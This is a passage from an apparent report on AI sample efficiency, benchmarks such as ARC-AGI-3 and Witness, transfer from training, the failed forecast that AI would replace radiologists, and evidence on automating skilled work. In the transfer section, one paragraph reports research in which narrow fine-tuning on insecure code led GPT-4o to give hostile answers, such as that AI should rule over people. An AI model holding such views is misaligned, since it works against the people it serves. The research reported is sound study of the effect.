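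Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, replied that animals are a misleading standard because so much of what they do is built in. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, without having learned to by trial and error. He called pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a point where other kinds of learning can begin. He also said that pretraining gives a model two distinct things, a store of facts and a general ability to work things out, and he suspected that models might do better with fewer of the facts.

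Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, said that models generalise dramatically worse than people. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Evolution may explain much of this, since our ancestors needed good eyesight for millions of years. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, and people still learn them from few examples. He concluded that people probably have a better way of learning, not just a better starting point.

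How quickly a model seems to learn compared with a child depends heavily on which part of its training counts as childhood. If all of it does, the model needs at least 10,000 times as many words as a child. If pretraining counts as evolution instead, childhood is only what comes afterwards, which may be a few thousand examples or a few lines in a prompt, and the model looks like a very quick learner.

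Pretraining should be counted partly as evolution and partly as a child's learning. Children are born knowing no English words, so pretraining covers much of what they learn in childhood and at school. But a network with random weights also has to learn from text that word order matters and that things mentioned earlier may come up again, and a child may well be born ready to notice such patterns.

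Sutskever's argument is good evidence against an inherited knowledge of algebra. It is weaker evidence against an inherited talent for learning in general, which would also help with algebra. The networks that Midler and Pan Vazquez evolved show that an inherited advantage can be invisible until learning starts, though only on the task they had evolved for. A student who meets algebra at 12 has also spent years counting, talking and following rules, so some of the speed that looks innate may be transfer from those skills.

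Counting words also leaves out everything a child sees, hears and touches. Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain around two million bytes a second, that makes

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

which is about as much as 30 trillion tokens of text at three bytes each. This may explain why children know where the key is and BabyLM models don't. It does less to explain how children learn grammar from so few words, because blind children learn to talk as well. Much of what reaches the eye is also repetitive, and a byte of it can't stand in for a byte of text.

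### Learning within a prompt

Large models learn very fast from a few lines in a prompt, but they need a great deal of training to develop this ability.

In 2025, BabyLM's organisers considered using prompts for some tests that require fine-tuning each model, which is slow. They dropped the idea because models trained on so little text could not learn reliably from a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work on the parts of a network that look back for a similar pattern and continue it in the same way. These parts appear only after a model has seen 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is about 20 to 40 times the words in a childhood, and more than a model would see in ten passes through the 100 million words.

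Pretraining looks rather like evolution in that a slow process that needs enormous amounts of data produces a learner that needs very little. A claim that "AI learns slowly" or "AI learns fast" can therefore be true of pretraining and false of the learning that follows, or vice versa.

### One method, three players

DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, is a classic case of fast learning without breadth. It started with the rules of a game and a network with random weights, and improved by playing against itself. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs, after four hours of training. In shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, it passed the leading program after two hours. In Go, it took 30 hours to pass the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

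The full chess run lasted only nine hours, but it took 44 million games on about 5,000 specialised chips. A person playing ten one-hour games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many.

DeepMind also trained a separate AlphaZero network from scratch for each game. The chess network could not make a legal move in Go, and nothing it had learned shortened the training for shogi, even though chess and shogi are related. AlphaZero resembles the imaginary learner A from the previous section, which takes every new task as if it were the first. Its learning method was general, but the programmers had to apply it to each new game because the trained networks could not.

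### New games without instructions

The ARC tests come closer to measuring intelligence as Chollet defines it. In the earlier versions, the system is given a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one into the other, then apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, held a contest on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, in 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning system solved 91.25% of the private puzzles, up from 24.03% a year earlier. A model trained from scratch with 76 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard, so good results on these puzzles do not always require a model trained on much of the internet.

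ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. Nobody tells the player the rules or even the goal. The player has to try actions, see what changes, and work out what counts as winning. Each level's score depends on how many actions the player used. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the formula:

score = (human actions / AI actions)²

A model that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 scores 1%, and one that takes 20 scores 25%. The score for a level can't exceed 115%, and an unfinished level earns nothing. The score measures sample efficiency. It counts only actions, so a model can use any amount of time and computation between moves.

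To set a human baseline, ARC Prize paid 458 members of the public to play the games in San Francisco, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. They got the same information as the AI systems and one attempt at each game. ARC Prize first used the second-best player's performance as the baseline, but later switched to the median because one lucky early choice could set a standard that hardly anyone could meet.

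ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people beat each one. In the 25 games with public data, players won 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the easiest game beat it, but only two of 14 beat the hardest. A system that scores 100% therefore does considerably better than the average panel member.

In March, every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Nine months later, the best scores had reached 81.2% on the standard test and 100% with extra help.

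| Model (2026) | Standard set-up | Provider's own settings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (March) | 0.37% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | |

The right-hand column concerns memory. A harness is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that, in the test where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's own harness kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a threefold gain,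 which would raise 7.8% to only about 23%, so something else probably explains the rest of the difference between 7.8% and 38.3%. Chollet accepted such settings as fair, provided that they are available to every customer and that nobody designed them for the test.

That distinction seems right, since a person who forgot every thought after each move would also do badly. Harnesses written for a particular game are different, because the programmers can supply most of the skill. They did so when an older model, Opus 4.6, scored 97.1% on a game its harness had been built for. It scored 0% on an unfamiliar game.

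When its reasoning was kept, GPT-6 Astra learned these games more efficiently than people do, using fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. In the standard set-up, more reasoning also lowered the cost. The run at the highest reasoning level cost $26,098 and scored 62.7%, while the run at a medium level cost $48,090 and scored 38.6%, because the model wasted many more moves.

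People were probably still cheaper than Astra. If each of the 458 participants came once and received the base payment of about $130, and about ten people tried each of the 135 games, an attempt cost roughly $40 and a win perhaps $100. Astra's cheapest near-perfect run cost over $17,000 for at most 135 games, or at least $128 a game. The gap is now small enough that the next price cut could close it.

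### The same skill on a different set of puzzles

If ARC-AGI-3 measures a general ability to learn rules, models that do well on it should also do well on similar games. *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a set of games for testing this. The player draws a path across a grid from start to goal, and a hidden rule determines which paths are correct. After a wrong attempt, the game highlights the squares that broke the rule. The set has 17 private games of 20 levels each, and people have solved every level.

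The best of 18 models solved 24% of the levels. GPT-6 Astra, which had scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, solved 23%. The test is harsh because a run ends at the first level a model can't solve, and all later levels count as failures. The models also had to work without writing code. Even so, they solved fewer than five levels on average, and the first four are mainly there to teach the rule.

To find the cause, Ning and colleagues told Claude Opus 5 the rules of a separate set of games in plain language, and its score rose from 59.9 to 97.8. General advice of the same length raised it only to 63.6. So Opus 5 could follow the rules almost perfectly but had trouble discovering them. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, could not use the rules even when it was told them, and its score rose only from 8.0 to 10.1.

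### Whether practice at one thing helps with another

Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so developers use it heavily for mathematics and code. Any forecast of broad automation depends greatly on how much of the improvement carries over to other subjects.

In 2025 Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues collected 92,000 checkable problems in six areas and trained models on different selections of them. The models got better at mathematics, code and science even when the training problems came from other areas. They made large gains on logic puzzles, simulations and questions about tables only when the training included problems of the same kind. The first three areas are common in pretraining text and the others are rare. Like the fine-tuning results earlier in the report, this suggests that the training mostly brought out abilities the models already had.

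Also in 2025, Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 models that developers had tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that had become good at mathematics improved little in other areas. To find out why, the team trained versions of one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. The versions trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other subjects, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse in them.

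Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal offered an explanation the same year. They compared models trained to equal skill on a new task by reinforcement learning and by imitation, and found that forgetting depended on how much a model's behaviour on that task had changed. Reinforcement learning tends to change behaviour less because it strengthens answers the model already gives some of the time, whereas imitation can move the model towards answers it would never have produced.

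A newer experiment with the Witness games separates practice from test more cleanly. Ning and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on 22 games for 30 rounds, with eight attempts at each game per round, or 5,280 attempts in all. The reward was mainly one point per solved level. On the 17 private games, none of which used a rule from training, the number of solved levels rose from 67 to 122 out of 1,700, and the score rose from 2.1 to 5.4.

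The trained model also improved by an average of 4.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 6.2) on four outside tests unrelated to grids. It gained 4.8 points at breaking invented ciphers and 2.3 at choosing experiments that eliminate wrong hypotheses. The gains on discovering physical laws (3.4) and on looking for evidence against its own ideas (6.1) were less certain, because their confidence intervals reached zero.

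The transfer is real but modest. After thousands of attempts at games of this type, the model still failed 93% of the levels in new ones. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, gained nothing from the same training, even on the games it practised. It might have been too small, but it also came from an older generation, so either could explain the result.

Transfer can also do harm, because training on a narrow task can change a model's behavior broadly, in ways nobody would guess from the task. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security holes. When they then asked it a handful of questions unrelated to programming, it gave hostile or dangerous answers about 20% of the time, for instance that AI should rule over people. The original model almost never did.

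### Do specialists win?

AlphaFold is still the best case for Goldfeder and colleagues' view that specialists beat generalists. It can only predict the shapes of proteins, which is all its main purpose requires. In a 2020 contest on that task, its median accuracy was about 92 out of 100, far ahead of every rival. It had learned from roughly 170,000 known structures, and its designers had built knowledge of molecular geometry into the network.

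The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is evidence for the opposite conclusion. The conjecture, about how the prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude, the same family of models that people use to write emails and software. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work but has said that Claude was far ahead of him near the end. The first version ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines.

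No specialised mathematics program had managed this, so a general system doesn't have to lose to specialised ones, even on the hardest problems. But the result is limited evidence of transfer, because Claude had an expert guide and a strict checker. A general-purpose model may also have had an enormous amount of special training in mathematics, and we can't tell from a proof how much of the skill came from that training and how much from everything else.

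Robotics gives better evidence on this point. In the RoboDojo test, an AI system controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. It beat most, but not all, of the systems that engineers had built specifically to control robots. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic says that the improvement extends to robot tasks on which it never explicitly trained the model. Because RoboDojo is a simulation, its scores don't show how well the model would control a physical robot.

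A general model can also write a specialist program when it needs one, so we may not have to choose between the two. Ning and colleagues gave Opus 5 a harness that let it run code on the Witness games, and its score rose from 30.6 to 68.1. Programs that searched for valid paths did much of the solving. When the researchers counted only levels for which the model had produced the winning moves without code, 4.4 points remained. Something similar seems to have happened in AlphaFold's field. Mythos 5.2, Fable's sister model, found a new way to predict the structures of capsids, the protein shells that can carry gene therapies, and accurately modelled 28 of the 34 it tried.

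Goldfeder and colleagues could fairly reply that specialised programs still did the searching. But an employer or laboratory would be buying one system that makes its own tools, which is very different from hiring engineers to build a new AlphaFold for every problem.

### Uneven profiles

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on a set of puzzle games after it had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous open problem about networks of points and lines. In one of those games, no leading model got past the first level in the official test, although eight of the 11 people who tried it finished all six levels. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this kind of mix of strengths and weaknesses strange intelligence.

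Their warning against reading too much into a failure also applies here, because the same model solved all six levels when its reasoning was kept between moves.

The models also differ in their strengths. On FrontierSWE, a test of long programming tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%, GPT-6 Astra 65.5% and Gemini 4 Carbon 61.2%. On AutomationBench, which covers business workflows, Gemini came first with 53.9%, followed by Fable with 51.4% and Astra with 41.4%. In the same issue where he celebrates the Riemann proof, Mowshowitz calls AI systems remarkably bad at writing.

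Fast progress on a test is therefore weak evidence of broad competence, particularly once developers know what the test looks like. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 became public, and the model nearly quadrupled the previous record on that test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes targeted training as a plausible reason, though nobody outside the company can confirm it. On the private Witness games, Opus 5 scored only about a third higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In one game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

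## The forecast that AI would replace radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton made the best-known forecast that AI's skill at one task would end a whole occupation. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who specialise in X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. According to The New Republic, he called it "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten.

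The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers no pushback from the other speakers on stage. He separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over reading images from Hinton's advice to stop training people to do it. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on what radiologists do all day, who pays them and how many scans patients need, and Hinton knew much less about those.

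### Reading the images

Some evidence for the prediction arrived quickly. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 program that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. For breast screening, *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a system that outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists while working alone and without access to the women's earlier mammograms. It also cites a review in which AI outperformed radiologists in experiments but only matched the readings they had made in real screening programmes.

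The strongest evidence comes from a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, an AI system first estimated the risk. Low-risk mammograms went to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and the system marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

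- With AI, screening detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. False alarms were about equally common in the two groups.
- Interim results showed a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload.
- Doctors diagnosed 12% fewer cancers between screenings in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women instead of 1.76). The difference was not statistically significant, and the data fit anything from 35% fewer to 18% more.

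According to the raw counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), screening with AI found 338 cancers and screening without it found 262, in groups of almost the same size. Over the next two years, 82 more cancers turned up in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference of only 11. So most of the 76 extra cancers found with AI would probably not have come to light in that time without it. Finding them early may well save lives, but some might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, takes the more hopeful view, because most of the extra cancers in an earlier analysis were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

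The trial began in April 2021, within the five years Hinton had given, and radiologists with AI did better than radiologists without it. It did not test Hinton's prediction that deep learning would beat radiologists, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Gommers says the results do not support replacing staff. Breast screening is also an unusually favourable case for AI, with one type of image and one main question.

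By his first deadline, Hinton was right about some narrow tasks but wrong about reading scans in general. His ten-year deadline falls in 2026. That June, he told Big Technology in *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026) that AI was taking over scan reading, but much more slowly than he had predicted.

### What happened to the radiologists

The advice to stop training radiologists did much worse. According to Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*, American hospitals offered 1,449 training positions in radiology in 2025, a third more than in 2010. The number of practising radiologists rose by 12% between 2010 and 2022, to 38,306, but because the population also grew, the number per 100,000 people rose only from 11.1 to 11.5. The American College of Radiology reports that the number of radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023,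 but that the amount of imaging grew faster.

Official job counts are lower and harder to interpret. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Physicians and Surgeons* puts the number of radiologist jobs at 28,700 in 2025 and projects 29,600 for 2035, a 3% increase that matches the projection for all occupations. The Bureau's survey of employers shows a fall from 31,960 in May 2023 to 26,770 in May 2025.

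The 16% drop in two years may not be the decline that Hinton expected, because both figures are uncertain. The 2023 figure has a margin of error of about 10% either way. Employers may also list some radiologists under "physicians, all other", by far the largest group in the Bureau's table, which might explain why the Bureau's totals are so far below the count of practising doctors. Pay and vacancies suggest that hospitals still want more radiologists.

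The Bureau puts radiologists' median pay at $420,860 in May 2025. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a survey of doctors by the medical site Medscape, which puts their average pay at $571,000, up 9% in a year. It also cites the recruitment site RadBoard.io, which counted 7,469 openings in May 2026. Of these, 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days, equal to about 4% of the profession. Radiology Business' *Best of the Week* (2026) summarises a report that describes the shortage as real but smaller and more local than people had believed.

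If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice and stopped taking new radiology trainees in 2017, the first missing class would have been that of 2022, since training takes at least five years after medical school. By 2026, five classes of at least 1,100 people each would be missing. That is more than 5,000 radiologists, or about one in seven.

The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital group, is the usual example of AI and hiring growing together. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) reports that Mayo's radiology staff had grown by 55% since 2016, to more than 400, and that the clinic used over 250 AI models across its departments. One model measures the volume of a patient's kidneys, which saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes per examination. But an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed put the national growth in radiologists over ten years at only about 10%,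 so Mayo is not typical. Its growth shows that a hospital can adopt a lot of AI and still hire radiologists, but not that AI was the reason for the hiring.

### Why the job outlasted the task

Hinton told Big Technology that he had based his idea of a radiologist on one former student, who didn't particularly like people and had found a job where all he did was interpret scans. Most radiologists do much more than that. Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, a summary of Mousa's essay, reports that they spend 36% of their time interpreting images. They also supervise examinations, decide which kind of scan a patient needs, explain results to other doctors, and teach, none of which a program can do just by reading images, even perfectly.

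Most of the programs also cover only a small part of what a radiologist sees. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *This job has become the ultimate case study* that 1,041 of the 1,357 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration were for radiology. But Mousa explains that a typical model detects one finding in one type of image, such as nodules on a chest CT. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. If a patient who comes in with a cough turns out to have a broken rib, a nodule detector will miss it.

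Models can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy when they are used at a new hospital, according to the Slashdot summary. Hospitals differ in their scanners, patients and imaging methods, and a model may have learned details that were useful only where it was trained. Developers who retrain an approved model need a new approval. In a 2024 survey that Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) cites, 70% of radiologists viewed AI tools positively, but only 46% said the tools' accuracy met their expectations. More general models are most likely to help with this part of the problem, since one system could look for many findings at once.

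Better accuracy alone would not allow AI to replace radiologists, because Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes in the United States, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. It is also unclear who would be responsible if an AI system missed a tumour. Gans notes that insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis because its errors are repeated at scale. A program's blind spot could harm patients at every hospital that uses it, whereas a radiologist's would harm only some of their own patients.

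Requiring a doctor to read scans protects patients only if the doctor doesn't simply agree with the AI. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* describes a study in which even experienced radiologists became much less accurate at reading mammograms when the AI's prediction was wrong. Beginners seem to be more easily misled. A radiologist in training wrote in The New Republic in 2024 that doctors learn to read difficult scans by first reading thousands of easy ones. If AI takes over the easy scans, hospitals will need another way to train the doctors who check its work.

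The remaining reason is that demand for scans can grow. Hinton now says "health care is elastic", meaning people use more of it when it gets cheaper or easier to provide. If radiologists can read scans faster and for less money, doctors order more scans. He expects the opposite in call centres, where he thinks AI would create little extra demand.

Caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, according to a journal article that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. AI can explain only part of that, since Mousa found that just 48% of radiologists used it. The population was also ageing, and more people had health insurance. Faster reading doesn't automatically produce more scans either, because technologists have to take the images. Jones (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer technologists than expected for its size.

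### When would jobs fall?

A rough formula combines the effects of faster reading and higher demand:

radiologists needed = (1 − share × cut) × (1 + growth)

Here the number of radiologists today counts as 1, share is the part of their time that goes on reading, cut is the part of that reading time that AI saves, and growth is the increase in scans. Suppose that reading takes 40% of the time and falls by 44%, as in the interim Swedish results. Total working time then falls by 0.40 × 0.44, or 17.6%. If the number of scans rises by 20%, hospitals need

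0.824 × 1.20 = 0.99

times as many radiologists as before, so the number of jobs hardly changes.

The table shows how much the number of scans would have to grow to keep the number of jobs the same under other assumptions.

| Share of time spent reading | Reading time saved | Growth in scans needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 44% | 21% |
| 40% | 100% | 67% |
| 80% | 44% | 54% |
| 80% | 100% | 400% |

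Reading scans made up close to 100% of the work of Hinton's former student. If a machine did all the reading, no growth in demand could save a job like that. Jobs for the average radiologist would fall if AI did most of the reading without a doctor, if it also took over much of the other work, or if demand grew too slowly.

The example probably overstates what AI saves in the United States. The 44% saving is relative to having two radiologists read each mammogram, and it is close to the 50% that Sweden would save by having just one read each. American hospitals usually use one already, so they can save time only if that radiologist reads faster or doesn't have to read the mammogram at all. In one experiment that *ESR Essentials* describes, AI made radiologists slightly more accurate, but they took about two and a half minutes per case with or without it.

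The formula also assumes that all the other work grows along with the number of scans. Some of it does, such as explaining results, but teaching and administration may not. If none of the other work grew, the same example would give 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.56 × 1.20, or 0.87, and 13% of the jobs would disappear.

The effect on jobs also depends on how fast AI improves. Caseloads grew by a little over 3% a year between 2018 and early 2025. At that rate, demand would take about six years to make up for the saving in the first row, and 16 years if AI did all the reading. Jobs could therefore stay steady if the change took two decades and fall sharply if it took three years. The American College of Radiology projects slower growth, with CT scans rising by only 25% and MRI scans by 17% by 2055. At that rate, even the modest saving in the first row would take about 30 years to absorb.

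### Early or wrong?

Hinton told Lohr in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected AI and radiologists together to read most medical images within a few years. His claim that he meant only image analysis is hard to reconcile with his advice to stop training radiologists, which makes sense only if they do little else.

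One can still make a good case that the forecast was early. Hospitals have kept radiologists partly because of payment rules, which governments can change. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in March 2026 that he was ready to replace radiologists with AI in some circumstances once regulation allowed it, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system*. He has a financial reason to want this, since radiologists have become more expensive. But a hospital chief's readiness to make the change is better evidence than a computer scientist's prediction.

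Describing a missed forecast as early lets its date move indefinitely, as the radiologist in The New Republic complained. In 2023 Hinton gave AI another 10 or 15 years to match radiologists, which moves the deadline to between 2033 and 2038. "Direction" also covers only the task of reading scans, not the number of radiologists. In 2026 Hinton still expected AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but when the interviewer asked whether there would be fewer radiologists than today, he said he didn't know for sure.

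A student who starts medical school in 2026 to become a radiologist will finish training in about 2036, near the middle of Hinton's new range, and may then work for 30 years. The past decade shows that it would have been a mistake to stop training radiologists in 2016, but that student's prospects depend much more on whether a doctor will still have to read every scan.

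## What current evidence says about automating skilled work

Radiologists have unusual legal protection, so they may not be typical of skilled workers. For other occupations, the most certain evidence comes from tests of AI on paid tasks, followed by studies of how much people produce with its help, and then employment records. An expert can compare a model's spreadsheet with an accountant's, but researchers can't observe who would have had a job if there were no AI.

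### Why tests on paid work disagree

OpenAI's GDPval test (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work into tasks, which take a person about seven hours on average. In one task, a police department's firearms trainer has to write a report for the chief about buying new rifles. Other experts compare the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and judge whether one is better or they are equally good.

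In autumn 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional in nearly half of the comparisons. That December, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2. The company has since built a second version of the test with longer assignments. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than its predecessor, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

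In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) got a very different result with models from the same period. They collected 240 completed freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. The AI received the client's instructions and files, and evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

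Length could explain much of the gap. The freelancers' projects took about 29 hours on average, or roughly four times as long as a GDPval task. If such a project were simply four GDPval tasks in a row, and all four had to go well, a success rate of 48% would become

0.48⁴ ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. The projects also needed videos, drawings and 3D models, and the AI systems sometimes delivered files that would not open or left out parts of the job. GDPval tasks mostly end in documents, and everything the model needs is in front of it. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* points out that models did less well in occupations where people have to build relationships over time or work out what a client really wants.

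Both of those 2025 scores are old for this field, but strong test results still don't guarantee acceptable work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own research. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, even though two lead its index of AI capabilities. Epoch AI is one small organisation with demanding work, so this is weak evidence about other workplaces, such as an insurance office.

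### Time horizons

The best-known measure of progress on long tasks comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR uses the times of their successful attempts as a measure of difficulty. It then runs a model on the same tasks, more than a hundred in all, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

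chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with an eight-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person eight hours. If k is 1, its success rate reaches 80% only on tasks of two hours or less, and 99% only on tasks of less than five minutes. The 99% figure matters most to an employer who can't tolerate mistakes, but METR doesn't report it because measuring it would take many more very short tasks.

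GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. By early 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could do tasks of about four hours with 80% reliability. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a doubling time of four months. METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues have since added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

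The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if the estimates of how long people take were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as two people's times usually differ, every horizon would be 2.3 times too long or too short.

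An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a day of anyone's job. METR's human times come from people new to the problem, like a freelancer or a recent hire, and someone who already knows the code would be quicker. The tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and an automatic check, and few jobs consist mainly of such tasks.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents completed its researchers' tasks without help.

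| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also depended heavily on the type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that the agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's trend gives estimates 33 and 41 times as long, so Naam concludes that the trend badly misrepresents real work. He is right that the agents fall far short of the trend, but the 80% threshold makes the gap look especially large, because success at OpenAI falls slowly as tasks get longer. The agents there still complete almost half of the tasks that take two to four hours, and those success rates at least doubled in seven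 months.

Judgment is harder to test because a computer can't check whether a research question is worth asking, as it can check whether a program works. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models' test designs "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

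### More code, but how much more software?

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to the company's code). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target.

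AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and adjusted for changes over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave estimates of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers think those methods understate a benefit that grows with practice. Developers gained only about 12% when they first began using AI, and their output took about nine months to double.

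The increase in pull requests doesn't seem to come from engineers splitting the same work into smaller pieces to meet a target, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The share that reversed an earlier change did not rise, but the total rose so much that each developer submitted about 1.4 times as many reversals as before. Reversals also reflect only problems that somebody noticed quickly, so they miss code that works today but that nobody will understand in two years.

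The company was also a nearly ideal setting for AI. It paid for as much AI as its developers wanted, and much of its code was new. AI raised output by 44% in codebases started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which was not statistically significant. A bank with 30-year-old software might see a much smaller gain.

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The company coped mainly by having AI review them. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68% and the share that drew a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%.

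Open-source AI projects provide weaker evidence of the same problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human reviewers typically checked a smaller share of pull requests with signs of AI use than of those without. The median gap was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared when results were weighted by contributor.

He and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't show what the added code was worth. The amount of code a team writes can grow much more than the amount of software it finishes, because coding is only part of the work.

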